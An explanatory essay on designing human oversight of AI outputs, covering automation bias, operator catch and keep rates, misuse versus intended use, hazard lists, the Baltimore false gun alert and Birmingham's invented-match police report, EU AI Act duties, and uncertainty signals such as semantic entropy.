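# Designing AI-assisted work so that operators notice wrong outputs and misuse

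## What operators have to notice, and why they miss it

Many organisations now give their staff AI systems that read scans, sort claims or draft letters, and leave a person to decide what happens next. This is usually called human oversight. Organisations expect the person to notice wrong outputs and to avoid using an output for a purpose it cannot support. The European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee AI outputs in high-risk domains such as health care, as Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) note in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, began studying the same problem in cockpits and control rooms decades earlier, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

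A physician records a patient's heart sounds with a digital stethoscope. Software labels the recording "normal" or "abnormal". It also displays a warning when a recording is too noisy to analyse. The physician reads the label, perhaps listens to the recording, and decides whether to order an echocardiogram (an ultrasound of the heart). The physician is the *operator*, the person who receives an AI output at work and decides what to do with it. The software's *intended use* is the purpose, users, inputs and decisions for which its developer tested it and a regulator approved it. In this example, the intended use might be to help physicians decide which children and young adults need an echocardiogram.

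An *anomalous output* is one that is wrong, or one that comes from a system used outside the conditions in which its developer showed that it works. An output of the second kind counts as anomalous even if it happens to be right, because a physician who was lucky once has no reason to accept the system's next output.

### What one person can see from one case

The simplest anomaly is a single wrong answer, such as when the software labels a recording "normal" although it contains a murmur, a sound made by turbulent blood flow. A physician who listens carefully may hear the murmur, but a generic check can miss it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent, an AI system that carries out programming work in many steps. They felt confident while missing silent defects, having run generic checks that were not designed to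 expose those defects. A physician who glances at the waveform and sees something shaped like a heartbeat has also run a generic check.

A *failure pattern* is a describable kind of case that a system gets wrong unusually often, such as soft murmurs in infants with fast heart rates. Each error looks like an isolated slip when viewed on its own. To find the pattern, the operator has to remember earlier cases, know how they turned out and group them correctly.

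Experiments by Vinas and colleagues suggest that physicians are poor at noticing uninformative AI labels, even when they see outcomes immediately. In the first experiment, 105 physicians saw 60 fictitious patients, one at a time, each with an AI label of high or low sensitivity to a drug. The physicians chose whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. Whichever label patients had, 70% recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Physicians still treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the rest. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the "high" patients and 51 for the "low" ones. The correct rating was 50 for both, the difference between the two recovery rates. In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was zero. The physicians'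 ratings were 67.6 for the "high" patients and 47.2 for the "low" ones.

Part of the difficulty is that the label affected what evidence the physicians saw. Those who seldom treated the "low" patients saw few treated patients recover in that group. The task was also artificial, with no histories or test results to consult. But these physicians had complete feedback, whereas a physician who sends a child home on a false "normal" may never learn that the child had a murmur.

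An *out-of-distribution input* is unlike those the developer used to train and test the system. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) described to physicians a heart-sound system trained on recordings from 1,500 people, none older than 21. A recording from a 70-year-old would fall outside that range, but software with only two labels would still return one of them, and the label would look like any other. An operator who knows the training age range can spot this problem from a single case, because the patient's age is on the screen. Other differences from the training data are harder to notice. For example, a new stethoscope that filters sound differently may change recordings in ways no listener would hear.

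Finally, a system that worked last month may begin to malfunction, either abruptly or through *drift*, a gradual change in its behaviour or in the data it receives. Schlicker and colleagues list technical errors, cyberattacks, drifting data and faulty inputs among the causes. One person sees too few outputs to notice such a change easily. Suppose the error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, and a physician uses the software 20 times a week and recognises every error. The physician would see two or more errors in about 26% of weeks before the change, and one or none in about 39% of weeks after it, so one week's count is weak evidence of a change. A hospital whose staff make 1,000 recordings a week would expect 50 errors before the change and 100 after it, a difference that chance would almost never produce. When Schlicker and colleagues made accuracy decline far more steeply than this, 12.5% of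 their 48 physicians reported noticing. They suggest that hospitals and developers may be better able to detect such shifts.

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes what that detection might look like. In its example, an AI scribe drafts consultation notes and a second AI system (the "judge") scores them. Clinicians who audit a random sample might find more and more notes without follow-up instructions while the judge's scores hold steady. The paper proposes tracking such disagreements on a cumulative-sum chart, which keeps a running total of departures from the expected level, so that a small but persistent change eventually crosses a threshold. Crossing the threshold is a reason to investigate but does not identify the cause, since the clinic may be seeing different patients.

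### Misuse and overreliance

A correct output can also do harm if someone applies it to the wrong decision. For example, an insurer might obtain the clinic's labels and use them to set premiums. This is *misuse*, which means any use other than the intended one, whether accidental or deliberate. *Overreliance* is accepting an AI output that is wrong, which a physician can do even while using the software as intended.

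Operators need different evidence to notice misuse than to notice a wrong output. Listening to the recording again may show that a label is wrong, but not that the insurer is misusing a correct label. To recognise misuse, somebody has to know both what the developer tested the software for and what decision the label will be used to make. The physician may know about the testing but be unable to see how the label will be used.

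Older human-factors papers use "misuse" to mean overreliance in the sense given above. Parasuraman and Riley proposed this vocabulary in 1997, writing that "misuse refers to overreliance on automation". They used *disuse* for the neglect of automation that would have helped, and traced it largely to false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the condition is, and operators then learn to ignore the alarm. They used *abuse* for designers and managers automating a function without due regard for how this affects the performance of the people left in charge. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) also uses the terms misuse and disuse. It gives the example of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits.

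### Why operators accept wrong outputs

*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over other evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation and later in clinical decision support. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines two types of error that it causes in clinical work. In a *commission error*, the operator follows a wrong recommendation. For example, a physician sees "normal", disregards a faint murmur and sends the patient home. In an *omission error*, the operator misses a problem because the system raised no alert. For example, clothing rubs against the stethoscope and spoils the recording, but no noise warning appears and the physician does not notice. The two types overlap when staff treat the absence of an alert as an all-clear, because they are then, in a sense, following a recommendation.

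The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured commission errors. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast images. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers. Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced group misrated more than half of the mammograms that had wrong suggestions. The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so these percentages do not apply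 directly to a working clinic.

Credulity alone may not explain figures like these. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experimental literature in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and emphasized the role of attention. They found that complacency, the failure to monitor an automated system closely enough, occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. They argued that automation bias depends on similar attentional processes.

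Suppose that in the clinic 19 labels in 20 are right and a careful listen takes two minutes. The physician then spends an average of 40 minutes listening for each wrong label, while patients wait and notes go unwritten. The label appears whether or not the physician listens, but the other tasks make no progress without the physician, so attention may shift to them. Because errors are rare, attention to the labels may weaken further. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and automation bias in teams as well as individuals, so adding a second reader does not by itself solve the problem. They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, a strong claim that rests on the kinds of training researchers had studied by 2010.

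"Bias" may not always be the right word. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people described adjusting their oversight of AI tools to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Some chose to skip a check because the result mattered little, which is sensible if they judged the stakes and the error rate correctly. Others stopped evaluating without realising it at the time. People could also keep prompting and reading without reasoning about what the tool produced, so a log full of activity is weak evidence that anyone was checking.

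Lapses of attention explain why people miss errors they could have caught, but operators may also lack the skill to catch them. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why, using process plants and some examples from flight decks. When designers automate everything they can, operators are left with the remaining tasks, including stepping in when something unusual happens. Stepping in takes more skill than ordinary running because the process is already misbehaving, and automation has removed the daily work that maintained that skill. Manual technique deteriorates without use. So does diagnostic knowledge, which people develop through use and feedback and retrieve efficiently only if they retrieve it often. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time were relying on former manual operators, whose skills later generations would not have. Similarly, a physician who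 trained before the heart-sound software arrived has judged many hearts unaided, while a younger colleague with the same duty to overrule a wrong label may have judged few. The paper's final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge also pointed out that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control, and recommended that automatic systems fail obviously. Software that returns the same two labels for every recording does not fail obviously. Bainbridge's deeper objection was that if an organisation installs a machine because human judgement is inadequate to the task, a human monitor has no good basis for deciding which of the machine's decisions to accept. This objection has less force in the clinic, where an echocardiogram provides independent evidence. It applies fully wherever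 operators can check the output only against the judgement that the machine was meant to improve on.

### Measuring what operators catch

Two numbers describe how well an operator separates good outputs from bad. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the operator rejects or corrects. The *keep rate* is the share of correct outputs that the operator leaves alone. Suppose the physician receives 100 labels, of which 10 are wrong, and rejects 6 of the wrong labels and 9 of the 90 correct ones. The catch rate is 6/10, or 60%, and the keep rate is 81/90, or 90%.

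Overall accuracy combines the catch rate *C* and the keep rate *K*, so operators with very different rates can have the same accuracy. If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, the operator handles a share *eC* + (1 − *e*)*K* of all outputs correctly. For the physician, this is 0.06 + 0.81, or 87%.

| Operator | Wrong labels rejected (of 10) | Right labels kept (of 90) | Catch rate | Keep rate | Handled correctly |
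|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The physician above | 6 | 81 | 60% | 90% | 87% |
| Rejects a few labels, all of them right | 0 | 87 | 0% | 97% | 87% |
| Catches every error, with more needless rejections | 10 | 77 | 100% | 86% | 87% |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 90 | 0% | 100% | 90% |

The operator who accepts everything has the higher total because right outputs outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so the keep rate counts nine times as much as the catch rate. The better the system, the less the catch rate counts. At an error rate of 1%, an operator who catches every error and one who catches none differ by only one percentage point if their keep rates are equal. The total also gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. The physician prevents six errors but needlessly rejects nine right outputs, which is worthwhile if a missed murmur is more than one and a half times as harmful as an unnecessary echocardiogram.

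An overall gain in accuracy can hide assessments that changed from right to wrong. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), readers assessed patients before and after seeing a card with an AI system's results, and their accuracy rose from 49.8% to 56.8%. Of 800 assessments, 99 changed from wrong to right and 43 from right to wrong. The model alone was right for 71.4% of the patients, which suggests that readers also passed over a good deal of correct advice. Calculating catch and keep rates would require sorting the assessments by whether the AI was right, as Dratsch and colleagues did for mammograms. In a pathology study cited in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, an AI assistant likewise improved readers' overall performance but led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases.

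Raising the catch rate also tends to lower the keep rate. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) models checking with signal detection theory, which measures a person's ability to tell wrong from right separately from their readiness to reject. In the simplest form of the model, that ability is *d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(1 − keep rate), where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The physician's *d′* is about 1.53. A more suspicious colleague with the same *d′* might catch 84% of errors and keep only 70% of right labels. A memo urging staff to be careful may only make them reject more labels, without improving their ability to tell wrong from right. The paper makes a related point about teaching, that knowing AI models invent things is different from catching an invention in one's own work under time pressure.

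The physician needs to know which labels are doubtful in order to raise the catch rate without sacrificing the keep rate. The software could show a confidence figure. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches how often the system is right. If the software is well calibrated, labels shown at 90% are correct nine times in ten. *Discrimination* is how well a signal separates wrong outputs from right ones. Software that showed 90% beside every label and was right 90% of the time would have perfect calibration but no discrimination. The clinic could also turn a signal into a *flag*, a mark on an individual output that prompts the operator to check it more carefully.

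Other measures act on the operator. *Cognitive forcing* makes operators think before they can accept an answer, for example by having them first record their own judgement of the heart sound. *Onboarding* is the instruction and practice they get before using a system for real, and it can cover the system's known failure patterns. To test whether these measures work, the clinic can place a *seeded error*, a known wrong output, among the ordinary labels. Without some independent record of which labels were wrong, the clinic can count how often physicians reject a label but cannot calculate a catch rate.

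## Listing the ways bad output and bad use combine

Each measure addresses only some hazards. A confidence figure may help a physician catch a wrong label, but it does not stop an insurer from obtaining correct ones. A design team therefore first needs a list of what can go wrong in its own workplace, starting from a written statement of the intended use.

### Writing down the intended use

For the heart-sound software, the statement might read: "Physicians use the label, together with their own listening, to decide whether a patient aged 21 or under needs an echocardiogram. Recordings come from the two stethoscope models that we tested." These sentences name the users, purpose, inputs and decision, so they exclude, for example, a nurse working alone, a 70-year-old patient and an untested stethoscope model. A vaguer statement, such as "supports cardiac assessment", would exclude almost nothing,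 and a physician who suspected misuse would have no text to cite.

Naming related uses that nobody has tested also helps. For example, the clinic could add that the labels do not support sending a patient home without listening, clearing a child for sport, or setting an insurance premium.

General-purpose assistants make this step harder. No developer tests a chatbot on every task an office might give it, so the employer has to write a statement of intended use for each task and test the assistant on it. Until the employer does this, staff who use the assistant for that task are working outside any intended use, however sensible the task seems.

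### Sorting hazards by output and use

The team can then sort hazards by whether the output is sound (not anomalous) and whether the system is used as intended.

| | Sound output | Anomalous output |
|---|---|---|
| Within the intended use | Proper use: a correct "abnormal" label leads a physician to order an echocardiogram for a nine-year-old | Error in proper use: the label is "abnormal", but the child's heart is healthy |
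| Outside the intended use | Misuse of a sound output: an insurer raises a family's premium because of a correct "abnormal" label | Error with misuse: an insurer raises the premium because of a false "abnormal" label |

In proper use, operators have no wrong output or misuse to notice, but they can still do harm by rejecting a good output, which the keep rate measures. Most outputs from a good system fall into this category, so every extra warning and question the team adds to deal with the other hazards also burdens physicians here.

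Most designs for human oversight assume that the system is used properly but sometimes gives a wrong output. The physician can check the output against the patient, the recording and a follow-up test, and the catch rate measures how well the physician uses them.

Rechecking a correct label does not reveal that it is being misused, and may reassure the insurer's staff. Making the software more accurate does not help either, and may make the labels more attractive to people who should not have them.

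An error combined with misuse is usually the hardest to notice, because the misuse removes the check that would have exposed the error. Suppose the software labels 100 healthy children "abnormal". In the clinic, physicians listen and reject 60 of the labels. They order echocardiograms for the other 40 children, which clear 38 and leave two with a wrong diagnosis. Even if the physicians had accepted every label, scans of the same quality would have left only five. These checks make the software's error rate tolerable in the clinic. Now suppose the insurer receives the same 100 labels directly. It has no recordings to listen to and no reason to pay for scans, so it catches none of the errors and 100 families pay more.

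Misuse can also cause errors. When a physician uses software built for young patients to record a 70-year-old, the misuse makes the output anomalous. Correcting an error can also leave the misuse in place. If a family proves that its child's label was false, the insurer may refund that family and keep using the labels to set everyone else's prices.

### Making the list

The team can work through the hazards in four steps.

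1. List the inputs, outputs, recipients and decisions. Follow each output until nobody does anything further with it, and include people who receive copies for information only and documents into which staff paste it.
2. For each item, list the foreseeable errors and the foreseeable misuse. Test results and complaints supply some entries. Others come from asking staff what they do with the output when they are rushed, or when the person they are supposed to consult does not answer.
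3. For each entry, write down what the person holding the output could see at that moment. "The physician reviews the label" is too vague. "The physician sees the patient's age and can replay the recording, but does not learn how earlier patients turned out" is specific enough to use.
4. Assign a measure, and name the person who will carry it out.

The third step often shows that the obvious person is the wrong choice. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), separates oversight into at least three layers. People in the real-time layer correct or stop single outputs. People in the systemic layer watch how the system behaves across many cases and can retrain or redesign it. People in the compliance layer enforce regulations and contracts. The paper also warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible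 for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

For the clinic, part of the finished list might look like this:

| Hazard | What the person with the output can see | Who can notice | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Normal" label for an infant with a soft murmur | The recording, if there is time to replay it | The physician | A flag on doubtful recordings |
| A physician records a 70-year-old | The patient's age | The physician | Software that withholds the label |
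| A clerk copies "abnormal" into a referral letter as if it were the physician's finding | A finding with no sign that software produced it | The physician who signs the letter | A source label that stays with the output |
| An insurer asks for the labels | A name and a label, with nothing about what the developer tested | Whoever approves data requests | A required statement of purpose |
| The error rate doubles after an update | Perhaps one more wrong label than usual in a week | The developer or the hospital's quality staff | Regular audits of a random sample |

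No team can deal with every entry at once. Severity is one way to rank them, but if the team can't name anyone who would notice a problem, it deserves early attention even if the harm looks moderate, since it could continue for months. The list will also miss problems the team didn't foresee. The team can add these as incidents and near misses happen, provided that staff report them.

### Use error

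Explaining an incident as a physician's carelessness adds nothing to the list except a reminder to be careful. Medical-device engineers avoid stopping at that explanation by using the term *use error*, which William Hyman introduced in a 1995 editorial to replace "user error". International standards define it as an act, or a failure to act, that makes a device respond differently from what the manufacturer intended or the user expected. IEC 62366, the standard on the usability of medical devices, explains that the term was chosen because many such errors result directly from poor interface design and only some from carelessness.

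An analyst investigating a use error reconstructs what the person saw, what they were trying to do, and what made the wrong action easy or the right one hard. The analyst has to work from the screen as it was at the time. In 1998 Cook, Woods and Miller described how hindsight distorts investigations of medical accidents, because investigators who know the outcome oversimplify the situation the practitioners faced.

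Use error and misuse overlap but are not the same. A physician who attaches a label to the wrong patient's file makes a use error within the intended use. An insurer who buys labels for pricing, knowing that nobody tested them for that purpose, is misusing them deliberately, and a clearer screen would not have prevented it. IEC 62366 classifies such deliberate violations separately as "abnormal use".

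Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, objects even to the term "use error." He argues that work usually goes right because people make everyday adjustments, and that the same adjustments occasionally make it go wrong, so calling them errors after a bad outcome explains little. A design team can keep the term and still apply his argument by asking how the same action helps people on an ordinary day.

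### A cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

In October 2025, an AI security system flagged a student's empty crisp packet as a possible firearm at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Armed police then handcuffed and searched the student (Tsui and Sottile, *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*, CNN). The system, Omnilert, searches images from the county's school cameras for guns.

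The intended use was narrow. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained staff in the school safety department review each alert at once and either validate or cancel it. If they validate it, the department calls the police. If they cancel it, nobody does anything more. Principals and other staff receive the alerts and cancellations for awareness only. The update also gives the times for the evening of 20 October:

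| Time | Who | What they had to go on | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert | A camera image | Issued an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety managers and a police department facilitator | The alert | Cancelled it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal | The alert, and a cancellation that the principal had not noticed | Reported the alert to the school's police officer |
| After 7:17 pm | The school's police officer | The principal's report | Called the local precinct, because it was after school hours |
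| 7:23 pm | The first patrol officer | A report of a suspicious person with a weapon | Arrived at the school |

The false alert at 7:04 was an error in proper use, and the people responsible for catching it did so within two minutes. It became an error with misuse at 7:17, when the principal treated a message sent for awareness as grounds for involving the police. News of the cancellation had not reached the people who acted. One of the three people who cancelled the alert worked with the police department, so someone on the police side knew it was false 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

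Maryland's inspector general for education investigated, and The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reported the findings. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video, paused it and enlarged the image. The cancellation arrived as a text message, which a user zooming in on a phone could overlook. The principal noticed it only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and hearing from the police that they had cleared the school grounds.

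It is more useful to explain the missed cancellation as a use error than as a user error ("the principal ignored the cancellation"). A careful person would enlarge an image of a possible gun, and doing so on this phone made the cancellation easier to miss. The message went to fifteen people, five in the school system and ten in the police department, including some who had no part in the decision. Investigators could not verify that principals had attended the training the school system described, because nobody supplied attendance logs. They also found that staff had received no individual training.

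The principal's decision is easier to understand on this account, but it was still unlikely to be right. Staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% had required a call to the police, so calling about every unreviewed alert would almost always be a mistake. The principal probably did not know that figure, and had a picture that seemed to show a gun. Anyone who sends such pictures to principals should expect some principals to call for help.

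The school system responded mainly with retraining and reminders. The inspector general also recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, and asked staff to use the Omnilert app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. Those two changes address what went wrong that evening more directly. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reported from the findings that the school system loses control over the alert notifications once the police are involved. That problem is harder to fix from inside a school, and it means a cancellation needs to reach the police dispatcher as well as the principal.

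People still disagree about the original error. A company spokesperson told The Banner that the lighting and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun. The inspector general concluded that the position and angle of the student's hand had triggered the alert. The student is Black, and the family believes that racial bias played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software does not consider race or gender. But software that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes about some groups than others. Comparing false-alert rates between groups would test for that.

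### An invented football match in Birmingham

Officers in Baltimore County discovered the mistake as soon as they searched the student. In Birmingham, England, an invented claim stayed in an official document for weeks, and the police force took even longer to admit where it came from.

Aston Villa were due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. West Midlands Police advised Birmingham's safety advisory group, a panel on safety at sports grounds, which decided on 16 October that away fans should not attend. After public criticism, the group scheduled a new review for 24 October, and its chair asked the police for a written report. The chief inspector of constabulary examined that report in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026). The police report described a match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United on 9 November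 2023 that never took place. One interviewee told the inspectors that the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant.

The output was wrong, and the Home Affairs Committee's parliamentary inquiry, *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), saw evidence suggesting that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that staff did not at first disclose it to the chief constable. This case therefore also appears to combine an error with misuse. The usual check was again missing. Cooke found that some of the report's contents had not passed through the force's intelligence structure and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing it.

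Anyone who saw the claim could have found the error in a minute with a list of past matches, but only the person who ran the search had a particular reason to look, because they knew an AI tool had supplied it. The senior officers who approved the report saw just a plain sentence with a date, an opponent and a competition, and such detail makes a claim look as though somebody has already checked it. The advisory group saw the same sentence on 24 October.

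By 1 December the committee was questioning the chief constable about the match. The chief constable blamed "social media scraping" and denied that an AI search was involved, and on 6 January told the committee that the force did not use AI. The committee understood that people within the force had by then disclosed its use of AI. The chief constable corrected the record on 12 January, 80 days after the report went to the advisory group and 42 days after the December hearing. People outside the force could establish from public records that the match was fictitious, but they needed someone inside to tell them about the misuse.

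A useful test for incidents like this is to ask what would have happened if the output had been right. If Maccabi Tel Aviv had really played West Ham that day, the sentence would have attracted no attention, and staff might have gone on using an unapproved tool for police intelligence.

The invented match entered the papers only after the decision of 16 October, so it did not cause the ban. However, the committee found that an earlier letter from the police to the group's chair, on 10 October, contained questionable claims about disorder at a Maccabi Tel Aviv match in Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search. Not all the errors came from AI. The report of 24 October gave the number of Dutch police deployed in Amsterdam as 5,000, but Dutch commanders told the inspectors that the number was 1,200 and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. The chief constable later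 called the figure a "professional assumption". Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, had influenced the force's assessments. Banning Copilot would not have fixed that problem, but requiring every factual claim to pass through the intelligence unit might have caught errors from both AI and bias.

A use-error analysis does not determine whether anyone is to blame. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) announced in August 2026 that it was investigating the former chief constable, three officers and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The investigation may not lead to disciplinary proceedings. A team designing safeguards can start before the investigation ends, because it already knows that the report could reach the advisory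 group without a full check.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act did not cover either incident, since one happened in the United States and the other in Britain, but it contains the most developed legal version of the exercise described here. It places duties on *providers*, who develop a system or have it developed and put it on the market, and on *deployers*, the organisations that use it at work. Most of the relevant duties concern systems the Act classes as high-risk.

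The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use that the provider specifies, including its context and conditions, in the instructions, promotional material and technical documentation. Article 3(13) defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. This excludes misuse that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. It would cover a principal who receives a picture of an apparent gun and contacts the police. It would also cover other software that acts on a label, a recipient that a team could easily leave off its list.

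Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of both the intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse, which covers both rows of the grid. Article 13 requires them to supply instructions that state the intended purpose, accuracy level, foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, and human oversight measures. Under Article 26, deployers must follow those instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

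Article 14 covers human oversight itself. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it so as to detect anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
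- stop it.

The requirement about automation bias is the weakest if a team reads it as a call for a warning notice, because an operator can be aware of the bias and still have no time to replay a recording. The requirement to detect anomalies is stronger, because the provider cannot meet it without giving operators something to see. But Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system, and someone who receives an output third-hand may not be one of them.

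When a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, the Act bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities where it considers this requirement disproportionate. The rule is aimed at the moment when a possible match becomes a reason to detain someone, but the exemption may remove this check in those cases.

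The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, as the National Law Review reported. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. This group would probably include software like the clinic's. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the changes, attributes the burden on companies partly to delays to the technical standards that providers would use to show compliance.

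Foreseeable misuse already has legal consequences in one area. The same regulation bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Since 2 December 2026, the ban has covered systems built for other purposes if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards against it.

The duty on AI literacy also already applies, and it covers providers and deployers of all AI systems, whether high-risk or not. The original Article 4, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 4 AI literacy*, required them to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The amended article requires measures to support the development of that literacy. KI-Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that organisations no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches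 a certain level. The European Union said that strict obligations did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened small ones most. An employer could therefore meet the duty with a general course on AI. Staff might learn from it that AI systems make mistakes, but not which outputs of the systems they use are for awareness only, or whom to call when the safety office does not answer. Those instructions have to come from the employer's own list of hazards.

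## Choosing signals that mark an output as doubtful

The clinic's hazard list proposes a flag on doubtful recordings, so the software needs a way to identify them. There are six main candidates for a warning signal. Some require access to a model's internal calculations or training data, which a hospital usually lacks if it buys a chatbot from a large developer.

Suppose the clinic that uses the heart-sound software also uses a language model to answer questions about patients' notes. A physician asks when a child last had an echocardiogram, and the model outputs "March 2024".

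### How a computer produces each signal

The simplest signal is *stated confidence*, a number from 0 to 100 that the model is prompted to give with its answer. This works with any language model and needs almost no extra computation, but the model generates the number in the same way as the rest of its text, so nothing guarantees that answers marked 95 are right 95% of the time. In a variant, the model is prompted in a second step to judge whether its answer was correct.

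*Token probability* is the probability that a language model calculates for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) as it writes. Suppose "March" had a probability of 0.9 and "2024" a probability of 0.4. Multiplying them gives 0.36 for the whole date. Because multiplying gives every long answer a low score, developers usually average the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which here is equivalent to 0.6 per token. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey of these methods, warns that length still biases the score. Wording also affects it. If the model divides its probability between "March 2024" and "03/2024", either answer gets a lower score, even though only the format is uncertain. The heart-sound software has a simpler equivalent, the probability it calculates for each of its two labels.

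Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, so asking the same question again can produce a different answer. *Agreement among repeated samples* uses this variation to flag doubtful answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) put each question to GPT-5-mini 20 times. For multiple-choice questions, it measured the share of responses that matched the most common answer. For free text it used *semantic entropy*, which first groups answers that have the same meaning. Two answers have the same meaning if each implies the other, which a separate language model can judge. The entropy is then *H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is each group's share of the answers. If 14 of 20 answers date the echocardiogram to March 2024, four date it to March 2023 and two report no echocardiogram, agreement is 70% and the entropy is 0.80. If all 20 match,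 the entropy is zero. The drawback is that the clinic has to pay for 20 answers to each question.

A model can also give the same wrong answer all 20 times. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) proposes asking several models of similar size the same question and measuring how far their answers differ in meaning. It reports that this *disagreement between models* reliably identified confident wrong answers. The method cannot expose a mistake that all the models make, for example because the notes contain the wrong date.

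*Distance from the training data* is calculated from the input. The developer turns each recording into a list of measurements and calculates how far a new recording lies from the nearest training recordings. The crudest version checks each measurement separately, for example whether the patient's age falls within the range in the training data. A clinic cannot see a chatbot's training data, but it can measure how far a new case lies from the cases on which the clinic tested the chatbot. Those cases justify the clinic's own statement of intended use.

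Finally, ordinary programs can run *rule checks*. An input rule might reject recordings shorter than ten seconds or from an untested stethoscope. An output rule might check the child's file for an echocardiogram report dated March 2024. A rule that compared every match in a police report with a list of fixtures would have caught the invented West Ham match in Birmingham. But somebody has to think of each rule beforehand.

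### What each signal reveals and misses

| Signal | Single wrong answer | Failure pattern | Out-of-distribution input | Malfunction or drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence or token probability | Often, if another answer was nearly as likely | Only if confidence is lower on those cases | Unreliable, since confidence can be high | Sometimes, as a falling average |
| Agreement among samples | If the answers vary | Misses errors that the model repeats | Unreliable, since the samples can agree | Sometimes, as a falling average |
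| Disagreement between models | Unless the models share the error | If the other models lack the weakness | Sometimes, if their training data differed | Yes, if only one model has changed |
| Distance from the training data | No | Only if such cases were also rare in training | Yes, if the measurements capture the difference | Changed inputs, but not faults inside the software |
| Rule checks | If it breaks a rule | Once somebody has found the pattern and written a rule | Known limits, such as age | Missing data and damaged files |

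Software can report high confidence on an out-of-distribution input because of how it calculates probabilities. Many classifiers add up the evidence for "abnormal" into a score *s* and convert it into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*s*</sup>). Suppose the young patients' recordings gave scores between −3 and 3, which correspond to probabilities of about 5% and 95%. A 70-year-old's heart might produce a measurement three times as large as any in the training data and push the score to 9. The formula then gives 99.99%, regardless of how many 70-year-olds the developer recorded.

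Measuring how far an input is from the training data can flag unfamiliar cases, but the software can also mislabel familiar ones. For example, it may mislabel infants with soft murmurs even if the training data contains hundreds of them. A clinic therefore needs at least one signal based on the input and one based on the output. It also needs separate safeguards against misuse.

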